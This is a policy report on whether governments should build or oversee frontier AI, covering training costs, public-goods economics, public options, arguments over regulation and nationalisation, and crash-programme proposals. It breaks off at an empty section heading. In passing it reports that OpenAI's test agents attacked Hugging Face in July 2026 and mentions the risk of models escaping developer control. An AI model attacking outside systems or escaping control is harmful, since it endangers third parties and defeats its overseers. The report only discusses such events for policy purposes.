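# Building and Overseeing Powerful AI as a Public Undertaking: Proposals, Requirements and Precedents

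## What is being proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

A small number of private companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Some technologists, economists and legislators want governments to build such systems too, alone or jointly with other states. Others would leave development to companies and give governments the staff, computers and legal powers to supervise them. Both groups see powerful AI as a matter for public institutions, like the post and the roads. Critics of both doubt that a government could keep pace with the technology.

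What a government would have to own, rent or inspect depends on how an AI model comes into existence.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable in existence at a given time. Developing one mainly produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. *Public AI* (2025), a white paper on AI under public control from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between artificial neurons arranged in layers. During training, the network makes a prediction, a program measures the error, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a great many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the chips to run the model can use it without the developer's consent.

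Building powerful AI starts with hardware. The computation runs mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for computer games that suit AI because they carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia supplies most high-end GPUs and owns CUDA, the software most AI researchers use to run them, so changing supplier is harder than just buying a different chip. A single data centre holds tens of thousands of GPUs, along with storage, networking and cooling equipment, and needs a great deal of electricity. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) notes that New York State put the computers of its research consortium, Empire AI, in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful.

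Developers next gather text, images and code from the web, licensed archives and their own users, filter out the poor material, and cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, they train a language model to predict the next token in this data. This produces a base model, which is not yet ready for public use. In post-training, they refine it with worked examples, from medicine for instance, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other AI systems rate as better. They test the model on standard benchmarks and deliberately attack it to find where it fails. Finally, they serve it to users, a stage called inference. Every answer uses chip time, so developers keep paying for computing as long as people use the model. In practice, teams repeat these stages many times.

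Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb,

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The six stands for roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

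The formula also largely explains why so few organisations can make a frontier model. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that performance improves in a regular way when weights, data and compute grow together, and that raising only one of them brings diminishing returns. DeepMind refined this finding in 2022, showing that earlier models had been too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Compute grows with the product of N and D, so training a model with ten times the weights on ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the arithmetic. The cluster that xAI built in 2024 reached 200,000 GPUs by the end of that year, at an estimated cost of several billion dollars.

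Besides money, Public AI Network (2024), a group of advocates, lists two other barriers: the need for specialised staff and the need for user feedback, which gives developers with existing users a compounding advantage in tuning their models. *Airbus for AI*, Public AI's proposal for states to build AI together, reports that directors of several national AI laboratories have already asked for more coordinated public intervention.

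A public laboratory could spend less by building on a strong model whose weights have been published. It could adapt that model or use its output to train a smaller one, but it would still depend on someone else to make the large model first. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its own R1, a model of 671 billion weights, to produce versions as small as 1.5 billion, and outsiders shared more than 500 derivatives within a week of R1's release. In 2025, Bertelsmann Stiftung recorded doubts about whether ever-larger pretraining would keep producing worthwhile gains. It still expected computing demand to stay high, because developers were shifting effort into post-training and into longer computation when models are used.

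### Three things "public" can mean

Advocates often call AI a public good. The phrase has an exact meaning in economics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable if nobody can keep people from using it. A public good has both properties, and national defence is the standard example. A private good, such as a bowl of rice, has neither. A cinema screening is non-rival, but the cinema can turn away people without tickets, so economists call it a club good.

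Markets tend to supply too little of a public good, as an example with two people shows. Suppose each values a radio station at 100 and the station costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth building. If they split the cost, each gains 100 − 75 = 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 while the other listens free and gains 100. Each therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the station is not built. A tax can fund it, but the government then has to guess how much people value the station, and they have reasons to misreport this.

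Applied to AI, the definition gives results that do not follow ownership.

| Case | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published safety method | No | No, unless a patent covers it | Public good |
| Open model weights | No | Hardly, once copies circulate | Public good |
| Time on a public computer | Yes | Yes, through accounts and allocations | Private good |
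| A closed chatbot | Little while servers have room, more when they fill up | Yes, through accounts and prices | Club good, closer to a private one under load |

The safety method, a published technique for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model, is the clearest example of a public good. It is comparable to the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, rather than to any particular steam engine, which is not. Open weights are also public goods, with two qualifications. Some companies attach licence conditions, so exclusion remains possible in law even where it is difficult in practice. Non-excludable also means that nobody can shut out malicious users, so the economist's term "public good" does not imply approval.

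Time on a public computer is a private good, even when taxpayers own the whole machine. An hour of GPU time that one laboratory uses is unavailable to any other, and the operator decides who may log in. Cloud companies sell the same kind of good. A case for public computing has to rest on something else, such as the openly published research it makes possible.

Calling something a public good, saying that the public owns it, and saying that it is good for the public are three separate claims. DeepSeek's published weights nearly meet the economist's definition of a public good, but a private company made them. A closed commercial program that reads X-rays well may do the public a lot of good, though it is neither a public good nor publicly owned. Public ownership does not guarantee public benefit. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Public Options Tool Kit* (2026), which favours public provision,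 warns that a corrupt administration can use its power over such services to enrich itself between elections.

Proposals often treat these claims as one, sometimes on purpose. The Public AI Network makes "permanent public goods" one of its three requirements, then suggests usage fees and different prices for different tiers of capability, which only work if the provider can turn away people who do not pay. It explains in a footnote that it chose "public" to unite a coalition and hopes the word can be "vague but exciting". Bertelsmann Stiftung is more careful, asking separately whether a system is open and accessible, serves public purposes and is under public control. It treats control as the minimum condition, which oversight or funding can meet as well as ownership.

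Public provision can itself make a good non-excludable, because a government that gives something away has no reason to develop a way of charging for it. But the public-goods argument supports paying for published safety research, test methods and shared datasets much more directly than it supports a government chatbot. The case for a chatbot has to rest on other arguments, about market power, security or democratic control.

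### Public AI, public options and state capacity

In this report, public AI means AI computing, data or models that a public body owns, funds or runs for public purposes. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman, 2024) also included utility-style regulation of private AI companies, and *Policy 101* (Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir) adopted that definition. A year later, Sitaraman and Parek excluded regulation, along with open-source projects that no government backs. A looser definition makes it easier to find support for "public AI" among people who want quite different things. "Sovereign AI", by contrast, means AI infrastructure inside a country's borders, which a foreign company may well own or control.

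A public option is narrower than public AI. The Roosevelt Institute, following the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott, defines it as a government programme that provides an important service at a reasonable cost and coexists with private providers, as the post office does with courier firms. For AI, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, want publicly run models that set a baseline which companies must match or beat to win customers. (Nathan Sanders is not the senator in the title.) Their example is Apertus, a Swiss language model that public institutions trained on an existing public supercomputer. They praise its transparency and respect for copyright, but concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance. Such a baseline can push companies to be more open, but it seems less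 likely to push them to improve quality.

Not every advocate of public AI wants it to compete with commercial systems. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Public AI*, condenses the Bertelsmann paper and rejects building infrastructure for that purpose, preferring to reduce dependence on those systems. But it also calls for open models as close as possible to the frontier, which would compete with commercial systems even if that was not the intention.

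State capacity is a government's practical ability to do what it decides to do. It depends on staff, money, information, equipment and legal powers. With AI it makes sense to split it up, since a government can be strong in one part and weak in another:

- the ability to build, which means training and running models under public direction;
- the ability to buy well, which means knowing what to ask a supplier for, checking what arrives and being able to switch to another supplier;
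- the ability to supervise, which means getting access to a company's model, recognising a danger in it and having the legal power to act.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US scheme to give researchers computing, data and tools, shows how far a government can go without building much. When Sitaraman and Parek described its pilot in 2025, most of the resources were donated. Amazon's cloud division provided computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided access to models. The donations got the scheme running quickly, but Sitaraman and Parek warn that heavy outsourcing can leave officials with a poorer grasp of the technology and so make them worse at contracting. Schneier and colleagues accordingly want the US government to outsource less and hire people who can create, evaluate and deploy AI.

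It is less clear whether a state must build AI in order to supervise it. The Public AI Network expects public projects to train experts who would later move into regulation, which is plausible but still a forecast. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is evidence against such a need, because it is a government body that tests frontier models it did not build. The network itself lists the institute, under its earlier name, as a public auditing service.

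### The four proposals, and how the call arose

Four proposals recur in the debate. Under a national public option, a government would develop a model and offer it alongside the commercial ones. A national crash programme would spend heavily to reach one technical goal as fast as possible, as the Manhattan Project did with the atomic bomb. Several states would fund and govern research together in a joint international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle-physics centre. Strong public oversight would leave development to private companies but give public bodies the power to test their models, before release where necessary, and to impose conditions. Oversight depends mainly on the ability to supervise and the other three on the ability to build, though almost any government that builds will also have to buy its chips from a private supplier. The proposals can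 be combined. Sanders and Schneier, for example, present public models as a complement to regulation.

The idea of government building AI is older than ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence Is Too Important to Leave to Google and Facebook Alone* appeared in the New York Times in 2019. In January 2023 a federal task force published its final report on the NAIRR. The Public AI Network traces the phrase "public AI" to *Build AI by the People, for the People*, published that June. Schneier on Security's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* cited energy and medical research, which have their own federal agencies, as precedents. In December 2023 Bruce Schneier linked the two ideas, calling the NAIRR a possible foundation for an AI public option in Inside AI Policy's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* (2023). White papers followed in 2024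 and 2025, and in 2026 the subject reached a wider public. Ezra Klein's *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands* ran in the New York Times on 31 May, as New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026) recorded. At about the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in the same newspaper that the public take half the stock of the leading AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* replied to Klein that government is good at sending out Social Security checks under well-defined rules but is not set up to produce commercial services efficiently.

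## Deciding whether the state should build AI or leave it to the market

The *Washington Examiner* objection rests on the assumption that companies will supply what the public needs. Supporters of public building doubt this for five reasons. Developers do not pay for all the harm they cause, competition rewards early release, useful work that earns little goes undone, governments come to depend on a few suppliers, and no public service sets a standard that private ones must match. None of these reasons, even if true, is enough to show that a government should build AI, because a law, a tax or a contract might deal with the same problem for less.

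In 2024, Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, made the national-security case for public AI in the United States. Glenn Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* answered them almost line by line. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and was once a contractor in government supercomputing, though he says he is not an expert in AI or policy.

### Accidents that other people pay for

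A company deciding how thoroughly to test a model compares the cost of testing with the losses it expects to bear itself, leaving out harm that falls on others, which economists call an externality. Suppose an extra check costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The check prevents $50 million of harm on average, five times its cost. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, perhaps because victims cannot prove what caused it, the check saves the company just $5 million, and the company has no financial reason to run it.

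Lockwood replies that a company's share price generally falls when it does something bad for society. But the price reflects what investors expect the company to lose, which leaves out any harm it will never have to pay for. Liability law corrects this more directly, because a developer that owes the full $5 billion has a reason to run the check. It stops working when the damage exceeds what the company owns, since a firm worth $100 billion loses no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $100 billion one. Compulsory insurance raises this limit but does not remove it.

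Public ownership does not solve this problem. The managers of a state laboratory would not personally compensate victims either, and people can sue the US federal government only where Congress has allowed it. Sitaraman and Pascal rely instead on political pressure from congressional oversight, the press and appointees who answer to the president.

Taxpayers could also end up paying for business failures. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* described a draft House resolution, led by the Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, that puts AI firms' debts in the trillions of dollars. The resolution would commit Congress to refusing extra money to companies and financial institutions that an AI crash pushes towards insolvency. Companies that expect a rescue have less reason to avoid risk. Congress could refuse rescues without a public model, though it might find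 that promise hard to keep in a crisis.

### Competition that rewards early release

Suppose two companies share a market worth 100. If both finish their safety tests before release, each earns 50. If only one releases early, it takes 80 and leaves 20 for the other, but it loses an expected 10 to accidents and so nets 70. If both release early, each nets 40. Each company earns more by releasing early whatever the other does (70 rather than 50, or 40 rather than 20), so both release early and end up worse off than if both had waited. People outside the companies may be even worse off.

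Sitaraman and Pascal expect commercial incentives to push companies to release AI systems without enough testing. Lockwood answers that he knows nobody working seriously on superintelligence who plans to release it untested, and that such a system would cost too much to run to be offered to everyone at once. His reply applies better to a hypothetical future system than to ordinary product launches. He also describes the industry as a land grab in which people work more than 60 hours a week, and one would expect companies to cut testing short under those conditions.

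Lockwood also uses the land grab to dispute Sitaraman and Pascal's claim that AI companies face too little competition and will therefore stop innovating. He asks how that can be true of such a fierce race. The answer seems to depend on the part of the industry. Sitaraman and Pascal count one GPU maker, three big cloud providers and a handful of laboratories. Lockwood objects that AMD also sells GPUs, but adds that chip designers all depend on the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Chip production can be concentrated while the companies that train models compete hard. In that case, a public model would add a competitor where there are already several, and the state would still have to buy from the concentrated part of the industry.

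A public laboratory might still behave differently from a company, since it has no shareholders pressing for a product. Sitaraman and Pascal would prefer public employees to be the first to encounter a dangerous new system, in a closed, classified facility. They point to the government's long experience of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. Lockwood thinks this comparison is meaningless because private firms are not allowed to compete in those fields, and he says AI companies guard their training sites at least as closely. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's test agents on another company, Hugging Face, is evidence against his confidence in company security, though it does not show that a government would have contained the agents. Secrecy also weakens the accountability that Sitaraman and Pascal promise, because journalists cannot scrutinise a classified laboratory.

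A state laboratory might not wait either. Much of the national-security case is about staying ahead of China, and Sitaraman and Pascal call the project a "sprint". If officials value a lead over a rival country as much as companies value customers, they face the same choice as the two companies in the example, and the state joins the race. Even a public laboratory that waited would do little to slow the others, because a company could still gain by releasing early.

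A testing duty works better here because it stops every developer under the same law from releasing early. In the example, both companies return to earning 50, which may be one reason a developer would ask for such a rule. Anthropic has drafted one, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Under the draft, the federal government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would assess the danger, and only federal judges in Washington could order a halt. Truthout points out that the laboratories might pay the evaluators' salaries, which would be a conflict of interest.

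A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Neither bill has the government build anything, yet the second would constrain companies far more than a public chatbot would. Although a public model costs taxpayers more, regulation is not always the milder choice, because even a testing duty compels people who may not want to comply.

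Neither domestic rules nor a domestic public model would bind foreign developers. Lockwood asks what would stop AI work from moving to countries with lighter rules, which is a fair question about regulation but also applies to a public model.

### Useful work that earns little

Sitaraman and Pascal observe that technology companies have spent billions of dollars working out which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. They also think companies invest too little in AI safety research, whose published results anyone can use.

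Lockwood doubts that companies neglect social problems, because hunger and disease are bad for business. But if a company reduced hunger, everyone, including its rivals, would share the resulting prosperity, so its own return could be small. His objection about cost is more persuasive. Tools for poverty relief or medicine are applications that run on models and data centres, and a government that built everything itself would spend most of the money duplicating those models and data centres. An agency can instead use a model that somebody else trained, for example to improve veterans' benefits.

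Ezra Klein's May 2026 essay calls for a publicly controlled model near the frontier, but most of his programme does not need one. According to an AI-written summary published by New Savanna, he also wants cheaper computing for universities and public agencies, guaranteed markets for AI that solves public problems, help for citizens in using government services, and new public datasets. His examples include AI that predicts how proteins fold. The public contribution in that case was the data the AI relied on, which came from the Protein Data Bank, an archive publicly funded since the 1970s.

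With a guaranteed market, a government promises to buy a product at a set price if it meets a specification, so companies bear the risk of failure. This suits a tool whose purpose officials can describe in advance. Research grants are better for open questions and for findings that others can copy freely.

The choice between buying and building depends partly on how well government contracting works. Sitaraman and Pascal think it works badly. They argue that defence projects run late and over budget, and that agencies return to the same firms because there are few others and they have already spent so much. Lockwood questions whether contracting is the cause of these problems. In his experience, first-of-a-kind supercomputers arrive late because the technology is new. He also points out that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have provided national computing through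 contractors for decades. A government would need to know how the costs of in-house and contracted AI projects compare, but neither side provides that evidence.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that public safety researchers need the means to build frontier models themselves. Lockwood calls this "not tractable" because it would mean competing with the world's largest AI companies, and he recommends working with them instead. How much researchers need to own depends on what they are studying. They can test a finished model with access alone, as UK AISI's work shows. To study how a behaviour develops during training, they need control of the training, but a small model is often enough. They need a frontier training run only for behaviours that appear at the largest scale, and even then a company might let public scientists observe its own run.

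### Dependence on a few suppliers

A government that relies on one company may be unable to switch to another. Sitaraman and Pascal warn that such a supplier can raise its prices, demand concessions or withhold a service because its leaders disagree with official policy. They cite Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network Ukraine used in the war. In 2024, Lockwood questioned whether a major technology firm had ever withheld a critical product over a political difference, and said he could not imagine a successful one doing so.

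Since then, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has tested both positions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, explained the background to Yascha Mounk in the interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic agreed in June 2024 to supply its model Claude for classified work, under a contract that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human intervention. The Trump administration expanded the deal in July 2025 with largely the same limits, then decided they were too onerous. Anthropic gave way on some points but not on those two. In February 2026 the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. Mounk called this step extraordinary for an American firm and said the normal response would have been to look for another supplier.

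Courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different rule. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

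The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse uses its customer wants, although Anthropic was holding to terms the government had signed. It also shows that a government doesn't need its own model to drop a supplier, since the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems earlier in the year. If the government built its own model, no outside supplier could object to its use for surveillance or autonomous weapons. People who distrust the company will see that as an advantage of public AI, while those who distrust the government will see it as the loss of a safeguard.

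An agency can limit its dependence more cheaply by keeping contracts with several companies, settling the permitted uses before it signs, and storing its data so that it can switch providers. Sitaraman and Pascal also want rules borrowed from public utility regulation. Non-discrimination rules would make chip makers, cloud providers and model developers serve all customers on equal terms. Structural separation would stop a company that controls one stage of the supply chain from favouring its own business at the next, much as US law once kept railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried. Lockwood finds the comparison with utilities weak because they serve customers in a fixed place, while AI companies face competition from abroad. He also asks whether antitrust law might already cover the problem.

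If a government fears that a supplier will secretly change a model, it can run a model with published weights on its own computers. It then controls the copy it uses without the expense of training one from scratch, though it would still have to check the original for faults or hidden behaviour.

### A standard that companies must match

In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Bruce Schneier wants a public model to set a baseline for price, quality and ethical practice. Sanders and Schneier prefer such a baseline to the senator's plan for the public to own shares in AI companies. They would use taxes to share the wealth from AI, and a public model to influence how companies develop it.

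The effect on price depends on what the public model is worth to a customer. If a private model has value v to the customer, and the public one has value g and price q, the company can charge at most

v − (g − q).

Suppose a private model is worth 100 to a customer, and a public one is worth 60 and costs 10. The customer gains 50 by choosing the public model, so the company cannot charge more than 50 for the private one. If the public model is worth only 20, the company can charge up to 90. But if a private rival already offers the customer a gain of 70, the company can charge at most 30, with or without a public model. A public model therefore lowers prices only if it offers customers a larger gain than existing rivals do. If Lockwood is right about how hard model developers compete, a public model would change prices very little.

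Sitaraman and Pascal argue that even a model reserved for government use would let officials credibly threaten to do the work themselves, which should push contractors to offer lower prices. Lockwood is sceptical because he thinks companies price experimental work according to its risk, so a government cannot expect both the newest technology and the bargaining power of someone buying a standard product.

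Customers can easily compare prices, but most cannot tell whether a company respected copyright when it gathered its training data. A company can therefore match the price of a public model and ignore its ethical standards. The Swiss model Apertus makes it harder for companies to claim that nobody can be open about training or respect copyright. A government could put pressure on them by refusing to buy models that fall short of that standard. Most of the pressure would come from this purchasing rule, and an existing public model would be enough to show that the rule is reasonable.

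Schneier also wants a public model to guarantee universal access and to give the public a say over copyrighted training data, over who gets computing when demand exceeds supply, and over sensitive uses such as policing and medicine. Subsidised accounts could widen access to existing models, though, and legislation on the other questions could cover private models as well as a public one. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute argues more broadly in Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026) that accountability should include the abilities people want someone to build, as well as the harms they want to prevent. This is a reason for public development because regulation is better at stopping bad products than at getting anyone to build the ones that are missing.

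### What governments do badly

The comparison so far has mostly assumed a competent government acting for the public. Jeremy Nighohossian, the Competitive Enterprise Institute economist who replied to Klein in the Washington Examiner, doubts the government's competence. He cites the failed launch of Healthcare.gov and the billions the US tax service needed to update old systems. He expects legislators to fight over where to put the data centres and to attach conditions about union labour or American-made equipment, as he says they did with subsidies for chip factories. He predicts that a public model would be obsolete before it was finished. Lockwood adds that a failure to pass the budget could leave an expensive data centre idle for days or weeks.

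The US Postal Service is a less informative comparison. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* cites the agency's $9 billion annual loss, but admits that such figures do not prove a federal AI regulator would fail. The Postal Service has to serve remote addresses that a profit-seeking company might drop, so a loss alone does not show incompetence.

Sitaraman and Pascal cite large federal successes such as the Apollo programme. Lockwood replies that the government innovates best where there is no commercial interest, and that companies already have every reason to develop AI. He sees recruitment as the biggest hurdle, whereas Sitaraman and Pascal see the need to hire technical staff as a benefit because it would make the government less reliant on contractors. That is a good reason to employ engineers, but they could evaluate and adapt models without training a frontier model.

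Even a capable government may misuse what it builds. Nighohossian points out that someone must decide which sources a model relies on and which values it reflects, and that a president could interfere with those decisions. Sitaraman and Pascal concede that federal agencies have spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Whether such protections would survive an administration that wanted to remove them depends on how much control ministers or presidents have over the institution that runs the model. Company executives can also impose their views on a model, but dissatisfied customers can usually switch to a competitor more easily than citizens can change their government.

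In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer describes markets as a discovery process in which competing firms find out which ideas work. He fears that officials would instead choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers to address concerns about AI with broad-based taxes or general regulations. His argument is strongest against nationalisation, his main target. It applies much less to a public option, which would add a public project while private firms keep experimenting, unless that project takes resources away from them.

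Critics of a public AI project disagree about how much it would take from private developers. Nighohossian says the government would be bidding for the same scarce chips and engineers as the richest companies in history. Lockwood, who is just as hostile to the project, sees "zero threat" that it would crowd out private AI. The difference is largely one of scale. As long as chip supply is fixed, every GPU the government buys is one that someone else can't. A small project would displace little private work but would be unlikely to match the leading models, while one large enough to compete with them would displace far more.

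### Matching the remedy to the failure

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes tests for government action on automated AI research that are useful here too. An intervention should target serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or clearly beneficial even if the feared risks never arrive. It should also avoid penalising cautious developers and creating powers that officials are likely to abuse. A frontier model built only as a precaution would fail the cost test, because the state would have spent most of the money even if the danger proved imaginary.

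| Problem | Least drastic remedy | Where the remedy runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Other people pay for a developer's accidents | Liability, backed by insurance | The damage exceeds the available money, or nobody can trace the cause |
| AI imposes steady, measurable costs, such as strain on the power supply | Tax | Nobody can put a price on a rare catastrophe |
| Competition rewards early release | Testing duty for every developer | Tests miss a danger, or the developer is abroad |
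| Public services lack useful tools | Public purchase | Officials cannot specify what they want |
| Companies neglect safety methods and open datasets | Public research | The question requires control of a frontier training run |
| An agency depends on one supplier | Public purchase from several suppliers | Every supplier refuses terms the agency needs |
| No company offers an acceptable model on acceptable terms | Public model, adapted from published weights where possible | Cost, delay, or misuse by the government itself |

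The effect of a tax on AI depends on its design. Sanders and Schneier mention Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy data centres use, and a tax on the tokens that AI systems process. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview by Jordan Schneider, the policy researcher Anton Leicht favours corporate income tax over token taxes. An energy tax specifically discourages energy use. A token tax would fall equally on a medical question and a fraudulent email, so it could raise money without doing much to reduce harm. A corporate income tax raises money from profits, but other rules would have to address the harm.

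A government should judge a public model by what it adds once cheaper measures are in place. Suppose a problem costs society $10 billion a year. A testing duty would prevent $6 billion of that at a cost of $1 billion, and a public model alone would prevent $7 billion at a cost of $4 billion. Either is better than doing nothing, but the duty leaves society $5 billion better off and the model only $3 billion. If the two together prevented $8 billion, adding the model to the duty would cost $4 billion and prevent only $2 billion more in harm. The model would be worth adding only if it prevented at least $4 billion of harm that the duty missed.

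A state may have reason to build a model when the market does not supply one that meets its needs. A government might need a model for classified work that no supplier will provide, or researchers might need to inspect every stage of training when no company will let them. A small country might want a model in a language that is not profitable enough for companies to serve, and find that adapting an existing model does not work. These needs justify building particular models, but not all of them require the most capable model in the world.

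A government that waits for cheaper remedies to fail before building AI may start too late, because assembling a laboratory takes time. *Build AI by the People, for the People* (Schneier, 2023) urged Congress to start public AI development soon, before AI became critical infrastructure. A government can address much of that concern by hiring engineers and buying computers that it would use anyway to test private models and do public research. With them, it could start building faster if it later decided to, and they would still be useful if it never did.

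## Choosing a national form: public option, crash programme or ownership of companies

A government that decides to build AI, or to keep that choice open, has to decide who will own and run the system and who may use it. It also needs legal authority. A research grant needs only a line in the budget, but taking over a company against its will could require a new law and a great deal of compensation.

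### Four approaches already in use

Sitaraman and Parek sorted the public AI programmes they surveyed into four approaches, which many countries mix. In outsourced provision, companies supply computing and models under contract or as donations. In networked collaboration, the government funds universities and research institutes that largely run themselves. In state-corporate fusion, the state or its leaders own parts of the companies and steer them. In a public option, the state builds and runs the service itself.

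| Approach and example | Who owns it | Who runs it | Who may use it | Legal power needed | What two years could bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision (India) | Companies | Companies | Approved researchers and start-ups | A budget and ordinary contracts | Time on machines that companies already have or can buy |
| Networked collaboration (Canada) | Universities and research institutes | The same institutes | Researchers, plus businesses and agencies that want help | Power to make grants | Trained staff, published research, perhaps a shared computer |
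| State-corporate fusion (United Arab Emirates) | State funds, royal families and private investors | Companies | Customers and the government | Power to invest public money in companies | Data centres and models, if the state already has influence in the industry |
| Public option (Japan) | The state | A public body | Public researchers and companies | A budget and authority to offer the service | A computing service, or a model adapted from published weights |

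Sitaraman and Parek see speed as the main advantage of outsourcing, but their own cases do not clearly show it. By their account, India announced its programme in 2022 and took until January 2025 to offer more than 18,000 GPUs from ten companies. The companies keep the machines and rent them out at a discount for 36 months. Because the lowest bidders get the work first, critics fear that India will end up with ageing chips. Britain worked through its universities instead. It announced the money for new supercomputers in November 2023, and researchers were using the machines at Bristol and Cambridge in 2024. Already having experienced staff and suitable sites may matter more for speed than who owns the hardware.

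Japan's public computing service, ABCI, is open to companies as well as public researchers, though it is small compared with private clusters. In the United Arab Emirates, members of the royal families invest in AI projects while also heading government agencies, so outsiders struggle to tell public benefit from private gain. In May 2025, Sitaraman and Parek doubted that fusion could work in countries whose governments did not already control large companies or whose leaders did not invest in them. The US government has since taken shares in several technology companies.

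### The case for a crash programme

Some people think a much larger programme is needed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument for one in *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the cleverest people, to decide wars. He concludes that no start-up could protect its model weights from determined Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would amount to a weapon of mass destruction. He also thinks regulation would be too slow if AI systems began improving each other within months, because someone would have to decide every few days whether to continue.

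Aschenbrenner expects cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government to form a joint venture, modelled on the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He allows that the army might employ the researchers itself, but does not expect it to. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept vetting, monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. The government would keep the military uses for itself, and companies could develop civilian products once the danger had passed. Congress would have to find trillions of dollars. If every company agreed, contracts and appropriations might supply most of the authority the government needed, but it would need much more to force an unwilling laboratory to merge.

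In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a government body that makes non-binding recommendations to Congress, made a similar proposal. It called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. It also recommended multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked that the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of almost all others.

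Aschenbrenner said his main claim was a forecast that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, which could still come true. He expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027 after a frightening demonstration, such as autonomous hacking. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was close to what he described, but several months later the leading laboratories remain separate private companies, and Congress has not appropriated trillions for a merged one. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a government project might be a better way to build AGI but did not look very likely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Aschenbrenner seems to have been right that Washington would become much more involved, but so far its involvement has not taken the form he expected.

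The reply to his forecast is that a technology can be essential to an army without becoming a state project. Tanks and missiles depend on steel, electricity and computers, but governments mostly buy these inputs from private industry and keep secret only the final stages, such as the design of a bomber. Nuclear weapons are the exception. If a general AI model is more like electricity, a military can buy it and add its own secret data and tools, without the state putting the whole industry under secret control.

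The disagreement is therefore about how much a model can do without military secrets. The reply was stronger in 2024, when models needed a lot of extra software to finish a task. The Hugging Face attackers did not need military secrets, which supports Aschenbrenner. Still, even a model that works as a weapon on its own would not make a state project inevitable, because a government could restrict access to dangerous models without building one itself.

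A government can also mobilise an industry without merging its companies. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* points out that Roosevelt did not nationalise Detroit's factories in 1940, and proposes a "National AGI Consortium" funded by both companies and the government, with a private-sector majority on its board. The consortium would speed up power connections and fund shared research into safety and testing, but it would not be allowed to develop its own AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years. The state would help several companies towards AGI without owning any of the results. In its first two years, the consortium could probably do more about permits and test methods than about models.

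### The Genesis Mission

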